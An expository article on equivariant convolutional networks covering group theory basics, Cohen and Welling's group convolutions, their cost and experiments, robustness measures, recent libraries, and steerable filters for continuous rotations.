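# Invariance and Equivariance in Convolutional Networks: Group Convolutions, Complete Invariants and Robustness

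## Groups, invariance and equivariance

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image analysis, whose layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the input and compute how strongly each filter matches at every position. Training sets the values in the filters. Each filter produces an array of match scores called a feature map. Since the same filter visits every position, moving a cat from the left half of a photograph to the right half moves its pattern of scores without changing the pattern, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. A classifier usually ends with a layer that discards position, for instance by keeping only the highest score on each map, and the output from that layer onward is invariant to shifts.

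Ordinary convolution offers no such guarantee for a cat lying on its side. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extends the construction from shifts to quarter turns and reflections by comparing the image with transformed copies of each filter. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson et al., 2021) surveys later extensions to spheres and other curved domains. All of this work uses a few terms from group theory.

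### Groups, actions and orbits

A square photograph can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Doing any two of these rotations in a row gives a rotation in the same set, and each rotation can be undone by one in the set. A set of transformations with these two properties is a group. (The formal definition also requires that the set include the identity, the transformation that does nothing, and that the bracketing of a long composition make no difference.) Rotations of at most 30 degrees are not a group, because two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40.

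Shifts by whole pixels form a group too. Its members are pairs of integers, composition is addition, and the inverse of a shift by (3, 1) is a shift by (−3, −1). Combining shifts with quarter turns gives the group p4, and adding mirror images gives p4m. The order of operations matters in p4. A counterclockwise quarter turn about the origin followed by a shift of one pixel to the right takes the point (1, 0) to (1, 1), while the shift followed by the turn takes it to (0, 2).

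A group can act on several kinds of object: on points of the plane, on whole images, on the feature maps inside a network. If an image is a function $f$ that gives a brightness $f(x)$ at each pixel $x$, then a transformation $g$ acts on it by

$$[L_g f](x) = f(g^{-1}x).$$

The inverse appears because the brightness at $x$ in the moved picture is the brightness of the original picture at the point that was moved to $x$.

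The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group can turn it into. Under quarter turns, a printed F has an orbit of four images, an S has an orbit of two (a half turn gives back the same letter), and a plus sign has an orbit of one. A function is invariant exactly when it depends only on the orbit, as *Training or Architecture?* (2021) puts it. The choice of group therefore determines which differences between images an invariant classifier cannot use. Under all plane rotations, the orbit of a handwritten 6 contains something very like a 9, so Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, removed the nines from their rotated digits.

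The right group therefore depends on the application. A tissue sample can lie either way up under a microscope, so a program that analyses pathology slides can treat mirror images as equivalent. A program that reads road signs cannot, because a reflection can change a sign's meaning. Both examples come from *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021). Rotation can also change a sign's meaning, since a quarter turn can make an arrow that points ahead point left.

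### Representations

Networks compute with lists of numbers, so the transformations have to become matrices. A representation is a rule that assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each group element so that composition becomes matrix multiplication:

$$\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h).$$

One group has many representations. A quarter turn acts on points of the plane as a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. On a four-pixel image with values (a, b, c, d) listed clockwise around the square, a clockwise quarter turn gives (d, a, b, c), so it acts as a 4 × 4 permutation matrix. Applying either matrix four times returns the original input. Shifts of an image are also permutation matrices if pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other, which is how *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) sets them up.

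### The equation

Let $\Phi$ be a layer or a whole network, let $T_g$ be the matrix by which $g$ acts on the input, and let $T'_g$ be the matrix by which it acts on the output. Then $\Phi$ is equivariant if, for every input $x$ and every $g$ in the group,

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x).$$

Equivariance means that transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ is the identity for every $g$, so that $\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x)$.

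The two actions may look quite different. For example, a layer might read the brightness around a circle in the image and write it out as a row. Turning the image then shifts the row, and values that fall off one end reappear at the other. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar example, in which quarter turns of an image become shifts of its feature map. The equation requires that the output change in a fixed and known way, and that the matrices $T'_g$ themselves form a representation.

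Equivariance also constrains how a network generalises. Suppose $\Phi$ gives the same output for two different photographs of a face. Applying $T'_g$ to both outputs shows that $\Phi$ must also give the same output for the two photographs after both are transformed by any $g$. Cohen and Welling regard this as one of the main attractions of equivariance.

Making some function invariant is easy if the group is finite. Take any function $\phi$ at all, apply it to every transformed copy of the input and add up the results:

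$$\bar\phi(x) = \sum_g \phi(T_g x).$$

Transforming the input image only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. Undoing each transformation after applying $\phi$, as in $\sum_g T_g^{-1}\phi(T_g x)$, gives an equivariant function instead. Either sum needs one evaluation of $\phi$ per transformation, which means four for quarter turns but 200,704 for quarter turns combined with all wrap-around shifts of a 224 × 224 image. Convolution is equivariant to the shifts without having to process each shifted image separately.

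Invariance can also discard useful information. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly invariant but useless. Less extreme losses matter more in practice. If detectors for eyes and for a mouth each discard position early on, later layers cannot distinguish a face from a scrambled one. Cohen and Welling therefore argue for keeping features equivariant through the depth of the network, which preserves their relative positions. The last layer must still discard the pose. Invariants that discard only the pose are called complete, and they need a separate construction.

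### Which output a task needs

A classifier's output should be invariant. The probability that an image shows a dog should not depend on the dog's position or, if the group includes rotations, its orientation. The usual design is a stack of equivariant layers followed by one invariant pooling step.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example road or not road. When the image moves, the mask has to move in exactly the same way. An invariant mask would stay in place when the road moved and label the wrong pixels.

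Object detection requires both invariance and equivariance. Gerken and colleagues describe a detector that outputs, for each pixel, a list of class probabilities and three vectors, one locating a corner of a bounding box and two spanning its sides. When the image rotates, the class probabilities move to new pixels but keep their values, while the three vectors must also rotate. Similarly, a driving system must identify both that an object is a truck and which way it points, and applying an invariant layer too early would discard the truck's direction.

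### Why convolution commutes with shifts but not with rotations

The operation inside a convolutional layer is, strictly speaking, a correlation. With one channel, an image $f$ and a filter $\psi$, it is

$$[f \star \psi](x) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(y-x).$$

The filter moves to position $x$, multiplies the pixels beneath it, and the sum is the match score there. Now shift the image by $t$, so that $f(y)$ becomes $f(y-t)$, and rename the summation variable by writing $z$ for $y-t$. The score at $x$ is then

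$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,\psi(y-x) = \sum_z f(z)\,\psi\big(z-(x-t)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the score that the original image had at $x-t$, so the whole feature map has moved by $t$:

$$(L_t f) \star \psi = L_t(f \star \psi).$$

The renaming doesn't change the sum because the sum runs over the whole grid, and shifting the grid gives the same grid. Real images have borders, so the equality holds only up to edge effects. The usual nonlinearity, which replaces negative scores with zero, acts on each pixel separately, so it also commutes with shifts. A stack of these layers does too, because each layer turns a shifted input into a shifted output.

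For a rotation $r$ by a quarter turn, Cohen and Welling carry out the same calculation. The grid still maps onto itself, so renaming $y$ to $ry$ is still allowed, but this time the rotation gets stuck inside the filter:

$$
\begin{aligned}
[[L_r f] \star \psi](x) &= \sum_y f(r^{-1}y)\,\psi(y-x) \\
&= \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(ry-x) \\
&= \sum_y f(y)\,\psi\big(r(y-r^{-1}x)\big) \\
&= [L_r[f \star (L_{r^{-1}}\psi)]](x).
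\end{aligned}
$$

Convolving the rotated image with $\psi$ gives the same result as convolving the original image with the inversely rotated filter and then rotating the output. Equivariance would require the second convolution to use the unrotated filter $\psi$.

For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and the image is dark on the left and bright on the right. The feature map is a vertical line of ones along the boundary and zero elsewhere. If the image moves three pixels to the right, so does the line. If the image is instead rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise, the bright half is on top, every pixel equals its right-hand neighbour, and the feature map is blank. Rotating the original feature map would have given a horizontal line of ones. The formula correctly gives a blank map, because the inversely rotated filter compares each pixel with the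 one below it, and those two are always equal in the original image.

The equality with the plain filter holds if the filter looks the same after a quarter turn, but such a filter cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one. A layer can avoid this limitation by learning all four rotated copies of a filter. By the formula, rotating the image then rotates the four feature maps and changes their order, so the stack as a whole is equivariant although no single map is. An ordinary network may not learn all four copies, but a group-convolution layer generates them from one filter.

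### Kinds of robustness

Robustness to rotation can be measured in several ways, and a network may do well on one measure and badly on another. Let $C$ be a classifier and $S$ a set of permitted transformations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, mostly used an $S$ that combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image size in each direction.

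Accuracy under random transformations is the share of test images that $C$ classifies correctly when each is transformed by a random member of $S$. Accuracy under the worst transformation is the share that $C$ classifies correctly under every member of $S$. A classifier that fails on each image at one angle in a hundred has 99 percent accuracy under random rotations but zero under the worst rotation.

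To measure worst-case robustness, a tester has to search for the worst transformation. Engstrom and colleagues tried a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image. They also tried "worst-of-k", which draws k random transformations and keeps the most damaging one, and a search that follows the gradient of the classifier's error. The gradient search was unreliable because the error has many local peaks as the angle and shift vary. A search that misses the worst transformation makes a network look more robust than it is.

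If a classifier is exactly invariant, meaning $C(T_g x) = C(x)$ for every $g$ in $S$, both accuracies equal the ordinary accuracy on untransformed images. This is because $C$ classifies an image correctly under every transformation in $S$ if it classifies the upright image correctly, and under none of them otherwise.

When a camera moves around a bus, however, the far side comes into view and the near side disappears, so the new image contains pixels that can't be produced by rearranging the old ones. Three-dimensional rotations act on the bus but not on a single photograph of it. Testing a network on changes of viewpoint therefore requires three-dimensional models or several photographs of the same scene. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 30 objects from traffic scenes in random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier of the time,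 labelled 83 percent of renders correctly from common viewpoints, but for the median object it was right in only 3 percent of random poses. The random poses included upside-down trucks and objects very close to the camera, so these results don't estimate the error rate on the road.

More recent systems vary widely. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues had people and models choose between two labels for each object. On rotated objects, the best of five pure vision networks reached 70.1 percent accuracy, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7 percent and people with unlimited time 98.9 percent. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the networks, because the experimenters had picked nearly half of the rotated images from those that another network had misclassified. Later vision models also differed on a segmentation task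 in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), where SigLIP2 and TIPS lost much of their accuracy at extreme camera angles, while DINOv3 retained more of its accuracy.

To test accuracy under pixel perturbations, an attacker changes the pixel values of an image $x$ without moving it, producing an image $x'$ with $\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where the norm measures the size of the change. In the common case $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Two images this close look alike to a person, but so do an image and a copy rotated by a few degrees, even though the rotation changes many pixel values by a lot and puts the copy far outside the limit. Engstrom and colleagues found the two kinds of robustness largely independent: training against pixel perturbations did not protect a network from rotations and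 shifts, and combining both attacks reduced accuracy more than either alone.

### The safety question

A recogniser in a vehicle, a drone or a clinic will encounter objects in poses absent from its training data. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, several minutes apart, struck the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions, which injured nobody, to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, and a public statement by Waymo (2024) traces the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither account mentions a failure to recognise the truck, so the case shows that unusual orientations occur on real roads, but not that a more symmetric classifier would have helped. Testing every object in every pose is impossible, and Dinh and Deny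 (2026) still list unusual poses, scales and positions among the weaknesses of deep networks. Building symmetry into the architecture could reduce the need for such testing, because if the equation holds exactly, correct behaviour in one pose implies correct behaviour in every pose that the group can reach, including untested ones. This guarantee covers only the transformations that the designer specified in advance, and anyone relying on it in a safety case needs to know how well it holds on a real pixel grid, with a moving camera and under deliberate attack.

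## Group convolution, step by step

Cohen and Welling's 2016 network is equivariant to p4, the group of whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. The first layer matches the image against four rotated copies of each filter. Later layers combine the results while keeping track of rotation, and a final maximum over the four rotations makes the output invariant.

### The first layer

Instead of only shifting a filter $\psi$ across the image, a group convolution moves it by every element $g$ of the group, so a p4 layer computes a match score for each combination of position and rotation:

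$$(f \star \psi)(g) = \sum_k \sum_y \psi_k(g^{-1}y)\,f_k(y).$$

Here $y$ runs over the pixels and $k$ over the input channels, for example red, green and blue. Every element of p4 is a rotation $s$ about the origin followed by a shift $t$, so $g^{-1}y = s^{-1}(y-t)$. With one channel, the formula becomes

$$[f \star \psi](t,s) = \sum_y f(y)\,[L_s\psi](y-t),$$

which is the ordinary correlation of the image with the filter rotated by $s$. Each filter therefore produces four planar maps, one per rotation. Cohen and Welling treat the four as a single feature map, which is a function on the group and no longer a function on the pixel grid.

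For example, take a 3 × 3 patch with ones in its left column and a filter with +1 in the left column and −1 in the right:

$$f=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the filter upright, the patch's three ones line up with three +1s, so the score is 3. A counterclockwise quarter turn moves the filter's +1s to the bottom row and its −1s to the top row. The patch's left column then lines up with one +1, one zero and one −1, so the score is 0. After a half turn, the ones line up with three −1s, which gives −3, and the last quarter turn gives 0 again. The four scores are (3, 0, −3, 0).

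Turning the patch counterclockwise by a quarter turn moves the ones to its bottom row. The upright filter now scores 0, the filter turned once scores 3, and the remaining two score 0 and −3. The list is now (0, 3, 0, −3), the old list shifted by one place with the last entry moved to the front. The maximum is still 3.

When a full image rotates by a quarter turn, the patch also changes position, so each of the four planar maps rotates with the image and moves into the next slot.

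### Later layers

The second layer receives functions on the group, so its filters have to be functions on the group as well. In a p4 network, a 3 × 3 filter in the second layer has 36 weights per input channel, arranged as four 3 × 3 grids, one for each orientation of the incoming feature. The correlation now sums over the whole group $G$:

$$(f \star \psi)(g) = \sum_k \sum_{h \in G} \psi_k(g^{-1}h)\,f_k(h).$$

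If $g$ has shift $t$ and rotation $s$, and $h$ has shift $t'$ and rotation $s'$, then $g^{-1}h$ has shift $s^{-1}(t'-t)$ and rotation $s^{-1}s'$. So the weight on an incoming feature depends on the feature's position and orientation relative to the filter's pose.

Suppose a second-layer filter has large weights for a vertical edge to the left of its centre and a horizontal edge below it, so it responds to the bottom-left corner of a box. After a counterclockwise quarter turn, it should respond to the bottom-right corner, which has a horizontal edge below and a vertical edge to the right. Rotating each 3 × 3 grid moves the weights to the correct positions, but the grids must also change slots, because the vertical edge is now horizontal and the horizontal edge is now vertical.

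A programmer can easily rotate the grids in the wrong direction relative to the slots. Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, measured the effect of this mistake on an 8 × 8 grid. The layer was still exactly equivariant to half turns, because turning by 180 degrees in either direction gives the same result, but for quarter turns the error was about as large as the output itself. Testing only half turns would therefore miss the bug.

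### Why the layer commutes with the group

Let $u$ be any element of the group. Leaving out the sum over channels, Cohen and Welling's proof is

$$
\begin{aligned}
[(L_u f) \star \psi](g) &= \sum_{h} f(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h) \\
&= \sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}uh) \\
&= \sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big) \\
&= [L_u(f \star \psi)](g).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces $h$ by $uh$. This doesn't change the sum, because multiplying every element of a group by $u$ only reorders the elements. The third line uses $g^{-1}u = (u^{-1}g)^{-1}$, which gives the original output at $u^{-1}g$.

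The same calculation failed for ordinary convolution because the output was indexed only by position, so the rotation stayed in the filter. Here the index $g$ includes a rotation, so $u$ can move into the index. The proof for the first layer is the same except that it replaces $y$ by $uy$, which requires $u$ to map the pixel grid onto itself. Quarter turns do this, but finer rotations such as 45-degree turns do not and need different filters.

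A designer who wants a linear equivariant layer has no real alternative to this construction. A general linear layer from functions on the group to functions on the group has a separate weight $w(g,h)$ for every pair of output and input elements. Equivariance requires $w(ug,uh) = w(g,h)$ for every $u$, and choosing $u = g^{-1}$ gives

$$w(g,h) = w(e, g^{-1}h),$$

where $e$ is the identity. The weight depends only on $g^{-1}h$, exactly as in the correlation formula. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, surveys more general versions of this result, including a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that covers whole networks.

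Stacking such layers with nonlinearities in between loses little expressive power in principle. An equivariant map's output at one group element determines its output at all the others. Kumagai and Sannai (2020), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Equivariant Maps by Group CNNs*, use this to show that if an ordinary fully connected network can approximate that single output, then a group-convolutional network with the same number of layers can approximate the whole map. However, their theorem allows filters as large as the image, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights.

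### Nonlinearities and biases

The usual nonlinearity acts on each value separately, so it commutes with quarter turns as well as with shifts. In the example, (3, 0, −3, 0) becomes (3, 0, 0, 0) and the shifted list becomes (0, 3, 0, 0).

All four rotations of a filter must share the same bias, a learned constant that the layer adds to a feature map. Suppose the upright slot alone had a bias of 1. The example's scores would become (4, 0, −3, 0) for the original patch and (1, 3, 0, −3) for the turned patch, so turning the patch would lower the maximum from 4 to 3. The same rule applies to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map during training. A p4 network needs one scale and one offset shared by the four planar maps, and Luu and colleagues also compute the mean and variance over all four.

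In some designs, small parameter differences between orientations can cause large equivariance errors. Luu and colleagues built a group-equivariant network from spiking neurons, units that accumulate input over time, leak some of it and fire when the total passes a threshold. When they let the leak and threshold vary by 1 percent between orientations, the relative equivariance error after three layers was about 20 percent. When the orientations shared the same values, the error was at the level of rounding error.

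### Pooling over cosets

Max-pooling replaces a value by the largest value in its neighbourhood. On a group, the neighbourhood $U$ of the identity moves with $g$:

$$Pf(g) = \max_{k \in gU} f(k).$$

This pooling also commutes with the group, because pooling a feature map transformed by $u$ takes the maximum of $f$ over $u^{-1}gU$, which is $Pf(u^{-1}g)$. Many networks follow pooling with a stride of 2, which keeps only every second position and so preserves equivariance only to shifts by an even number of pixels.

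In an important special case, $U$ is itself a group, such as the set $R$ of four rotations about the origin. If $g$ has shift $t$, then $gR$ contains the four elements of p4 with that shift, one for each rotation. These sets, called cosets, divide p4 into non-overlapping sets of four, one for each pixel. Taking the maximum over each coset leaves an ordinary planar map that rotates with the image but has no rotation slots. In the 3 × 3 example, coset pooling turns (3, 0, −3, 0) into 3. The maximum discards more than the orientation, because (3, 3, 3, 3) would also give 3.

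A classifier does this once, after the last convolution, and then removes position information as well. Luu and colleagues, for instance, take the maximum over rotations, average over positions and pass the resulting numbers to a linear classifier. They tested such networks on all four rotations of every test image. Wherever they measured agreement, the network predicted the same class for all four.

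### Implementation and cost

To compute a p4 layer, the program rotates the filters, puts all the copies into one larger filter bank and runs a normal planar convolution.

For example, a layer with 10 input and 10 output group feature maps and 3 × 3 filters stores 10 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 weights, where the 4 counts the orientations of the incoming features. Making four rotated versions of each filter gives 14,400 entries. Rotation only rearranges a filter's entries, so the program can look up each entry's position in a precomputed table. It then reshapes the array into an ordinary filter bank with 40 input and 40 output channels. During training, the gradient for a stored weight is the sum of the gradients for its four copies.

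An ordinary layer with 20 channels also has 20 × 20 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 weights. Each p4 filter has four times as many weights as an ordinary one, so Cohen and Welling compensated by halving the number of feature maps on both sides of the layer when they switched to p4. However, the p4 layer performs 14,400 multiplications at each pixel, compared with 3,600 for the ordinary layer, and has to keep 40 planar maps in memory instead of 20.

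Let $S$ be the number of rotations and reflections in the group (4 for p4 and 8 for p4m). If the number of weights is held constant, the arithmetic grows by a factor of $S$ and the memory for feature maps by $\sqrt{S}$. If the number of group feature maps is held constant instead, the weights and memory grow by a factor of $S$ and the arithmetic by $S^2$. A network with 360 rotations, one degree apart, would need 360 times the arithmetic of a plain network with the same number of weights. Cohen and Welling acknowledged that listing every transformation may be infeasible for large groups.

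Their abstract describes the computational overhead as negligible, which is true of rotating the filters but not of the larger convolution that follows. The energy estimates of Luu and colleagues imply that a p4 network uses about 3.9 times as much energy for arithmetic as a plain network of matched size. The figure is slightly below 4 because the first layer receives an image without rotation slots and so uses less energy.

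To reduce memory use, programmers often loop over the group elements one at a time instead of processing them all in parallel, according to *Learning Symmetries via Weight-Sharing with Doubly Stochastic Tensors* (2024). *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) instead uses simpler filters. It shares one spatial pattern across all rotations and input channels and learns only how to weight the copies, which allows a wider network with the same number of parameters.

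### The experiments of 2016

Cohen and Welling first tested the design on rotated MNIST, which contains 62,000 handwritten digits rotated by random angles. They used 10,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the architecture and 50,000 for testing. The plain network had seven convolutional layers with 20 channels each. The p4 version had half as many feature maps per layer and took a maximum over rotations after the last convolution. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because the p4 network did better without it.

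The plain network misclassified 5.03 percent of the test digits and the p4 network 2.28 percent. The best earlier result was 3.98 percent. The digits were rotated by arbitrary angles, but p4 only covers rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. What the p4 network learns from a digit at 10 degrees also applies at 100, 190 and 280 degrees, but it has to learn about 40 degrees from other examples.

A third network pooled over rotations after every layer, and its error was 3.21 percent. Its output was just as invariant to quarter turns, but it had lost information about how the parts of a digit were oriented relative to each other.

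For example, two short strokes side by side might both be vertical or both be horizontal, and no rotation of the whole image turns one arrangement into the other. If the first layer pools over rotations, its output in both cases is "a stroke on the left and a stroke on the right", and later layers can't recover the difference. A network that keeps the rotation slots can use a second-layer filter that detects two strokes perpendicular to the line joining them, and this filter works at every quarter turn. In practice, pooling after every layer leaves some of this information, because a long stroke activates a row of neighbouring detectors and later layers can still detect the row's direction. This may be why the network that pools after every layer still did better than the plain one.

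The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Cohen and Welling replaced the convolutions in two existing architectures, the nine-layer All-CNN and the 44-layer ResNet44, with group convolutions and kept the number of parameters roughly the same. They trained each network with and without augmenting the training images by horizontal flips and small shifts.

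| Network | Group | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | shifts only | 9.44% | 8.86% | 1.37 million |
| All-CNN | p4 | 8.84% | 7.67% | 1.37 million |
| All-CNN | p4m | 7.59% | 7.04% | 1.22 million |
| ResNet44 | shifts only | 9.45% | 5.61% | 2.64 million |
| ResNet44 | p4m | 6.46% | 4.94% | 2.62 million |

The improvement is somewhat surprising, because most objects in CIFAR-10 are upright and the test images were not rotated. Cohen and Welling concluded that group convolutions can help even when the data are not fully symmetric. Small features such as edges and corners occur in many orientations even in an upright photograph, so sharing weights between orientations can still help.

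Augmenting the training data with flips and shifts reduced the p4m ResNet's error from 6.46 to 4.94 percent, probably because strides and image borders made its symmetry inexact. Flips and shifts belong to p4m, so in an exactly invariant network the transformed image would give the same loss and the same gradient, and the augmentation would not have helped.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the p4m ResNet44 did roughly eight times as much arithmetic as the plain one, despite having the same number of parameters, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) consider equal-parameter comparisons fair in terms of learning theory but not computation. They cite Klee and colleagues (2023), who found that rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of parameters on ImageNet but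 took far longer to train.

Later results suggest that symmetry accounts for only part of the gain. PyPI's *E(n)-equivariant Steerable CNNs (escnn)*, the page of a software library for these networks, lists the developers' own results on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. A plain network had an error of 17.1 percent. An equivariant network with about the same computation had an error of 15.55 percent, and an equivariant network with about the same number of parameters had an error of 14.30 percent.

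Luu and colleagues found less benefit on upright images. In their equal-parameter comparison on CIFAR-10, without augmentation, the plain network reached 79.9 percent accuracy and the p4 network 79.8 percent. The p4m network averaged 83.7 percent, but with four training runs per network, its confidence interval overlapped the plain network's. On the test images in all four quarter-turn orientations, the plain network's accuracy fell to 46.7 percent, while the p4 network's stayed at 79.8 percent.

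### Libraries and designs in 2025 and 2026

Few people now write the filter rotation by hand. The escnn library, which extends PyTorch and replaces the older e2cnn, constructs the filters. The user chooses a group and states how the input and output of each layer transform, and the library builds the filters those choices allow. Its introductory example builds a convolution with eight rotations in a few lines of code. The weights are fixed after training, so escnn can then convert the network into an ordinary PyTorch model that doesn't rebuild the filters at every use.

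*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) still uses the older library, e2cnn, with eight rotations on rotated MNIST. *TAGTorch* (2026), a newer PyTorch library, provides access to escnn and e3nn, another library for equivariant networks. *E3J* (2026) provides an open-source backend for equivariant operations on graphics processors and TPUs (Google's AI chips).

Many recent designs start from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers and repeatedly combine information between patches. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) makes such a network equivariant to rotations and reflections. Other designs use symmetry to reduce computation, whereas group convolution usually increases it.

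Bökman and colleagues do this for mirror images. Half the features in their networks stay the same when the image is mirrored, and the other half change sign. A linear layer can't mix the two halves without breaking this rule, so half its weights must be zero, and the computer can skip the corresponding multiplications. A p4m filter bank has no such zeros. It contains many copies of the same weights, and an ordinary convolution routine multiplies by every copy.

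Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) extend the method to the eight rotations and reflections of a square in *Quick ViTs*. A general linear map from eight numbers to eight numbers needs 64 multiplications. If the eight numbers are grouped by how they transform, an equivariant map needs only 12, which is 5.33 times fewer. In a large vision transformer for ImageNet, the researchers made the first half equivariant and then converted its features to invariant ones. The network reached 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for the standard version, and used 38 percent less arithmetic. It was only about 15 percent faster, because current processors handle small matrix multiplications less efficiently than large ones. On randomly rotated validation images it lost no accuracy, while the standard network lost 12.6 percentage points.

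A hybrid that switched to ordinary layers halfway through without first making the features invariant did slightly better on upright images, at 85.0 percent, but lost 13.4 points on rotated ones. Nordström and colleagues attribute its advantage on upright images to orientation being useful information in ImageNet, where most photographs are upright. They also varied the point at which the network makes its features invariant. Accuracy fell when this happened after only a few layers, much as it had on the rotated digits in 2016.

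## Steerable filters for continuous rotations and three-dimensional data

A p4 layer computes a separate match score for each rotation, which is impossible for a group containing every rotation of the plane, since there are infinitely many. Steerable filters avoid this problem because every rotated copy of such a filter is a linear combination of a few basis filters. The scores of the basis filters therefore determine the score at every angle.

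### Steering the derivative of a Gaussian

The standard example starts from a round blur, $G(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$. Its horizontal derivative $G_x=-xG$ is a filter for vertical edges, and its vertical derivative $G_y=-yG$ is a filter for horizontal ones. Rotating $G_x$ by an angle $\theta$ gives

$$G_\theta = \cos\theta\,G_x + \sin\theta\,G_y.$$

Correlation is linear, so the scores combine in the same way as the filters, and two correlations are enough to give the score at every angle. If $G_x$ scores 3 at some pixel and $G_y$ scores 4, the filter at angle $\theta$ scores $3\cos\theta+4\sin\theta$. The highest possible score is 5, at about 53 degrees.

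If the image rotates about that pixel by an angle $\alpha$, the pair (3, 4) also rotates by $\alpha$, like an arrow attached to the image that points from the bright side of an edge to the dark side. The arrow's length stays at 5.

### Features with a rotation frequency

The arrow can be written as the complex number $z=3+4i$, and rotating the image by $\alpha$ multiplies it by $e^{i\alpha}$. A feature has frequency $m$ if the rotation moves it to its new position and multiplies its value by $e^{im\alpha}$. Brightness has frequency 0 because rotation doesn't change its value. An arrow has frequency 1. The direction of a line without an arrowhead has frequency 2, since a half turn gives back the same line and $e^{2i\pi}=1$. The rules $\alpha\mapsto e^{im\alpha}$, one for each integer $m$, are the irreducible representations of SO(2).

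The p4 network already contains such features in another form. In the earlier example, a quarter turn changed a patch's four scores from (3, 0, −3, 0) to (0, 3, 0, −3). Multiplying the four slots by 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$ and adding the results gives 6 for the first list and $6i$ for the second. The quarter turn therefore multiplies the sum by $e^{i\pi/2}$, so the sum is a feature of frequency 1. It is one coefficient of the Fourier transform over the rotation slots. Poulenard, Ovsjanikov and Guibas (2022), in *Equivalence Between SE(3) Equivariant Networks via Steerable Kernels and Group Convolution*, prove that steerable convolution is the Fourier transform of group convolution for shifts and rotations in space. With a continuous group, the designer keeps the coefficients up to some highest frequency and drops the rest, which limits how finely a feature can distinguish angles.

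### The kernel constraint

A feature can consist of several numbers that mix under rotation, so the filter, or kernel, needs a matrix $k(x)$ at each position, with one row per output number and one column per input number. Let $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$ be the matrices by which a rotation $g$ acts on the input and output features. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, start from the condition

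$$k(gx)=\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g^{-1}).$$

To see why this is enough, rotate the input $f$. The feature at $y$ becomes $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)f(g^{-1}y)$, and the output at $x$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\int k(y-x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)f(g^{-1}y)\,dy
&=\int k\big(g(y-g^{-1}x)\big)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)f(y)\,dy\\
&=\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\int k(y-g^{-1}x)\,f(y)\,dy.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step renames $y$, as in the p4 proof. The second uses the constraint, and the two input matrices cancel. The result is the old output at $g^{-1}x$, multiplied by $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$, as equivariance requires.

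For plane rotations the constraint is easy to solve. Let the input feature have frequency $m_{\text{in}}$ and the output feature $m_{\text{out}}$, and describe positions by radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$. For a rotation by $\theta$, the constraint becomes

$$k(r,\varphi+\theta)=e^{i(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})\theta}\,k(r,\varphi).$$

Setting $\varphi=0$ and then writing $\varphi$ for $\theta$ gives

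$$k(r,\varphi)=R(r)\,e^{i(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})\varphi}.$$

The two frequencies determine how the kernel varies with angle. Rotation doesn't change the radius, so the constraint leaves the radial profile $R(r)$ free, and training learns only this complex-valued function.

The Gaussian derivatives take brightness as input and give an arrow as output, because their combined kernel $G_x+iG_y=-re^{i\varphi}G$ contains the factor $e^{i\varphi}$. A layer can also turn arrows back into a number that rotation doesn't change, using a kernel with the factor $e^{-i\varphi}$. When this kernel is centred on a bright disc, the arrow at angle $\varphi$ on the rim points outwards, in direction $\varphi$. The factor turns all these arrows to direction zero, so they add up. Along a straight edge through the centre, the arrows are parallel, so the contributions from opposite sides cancel.

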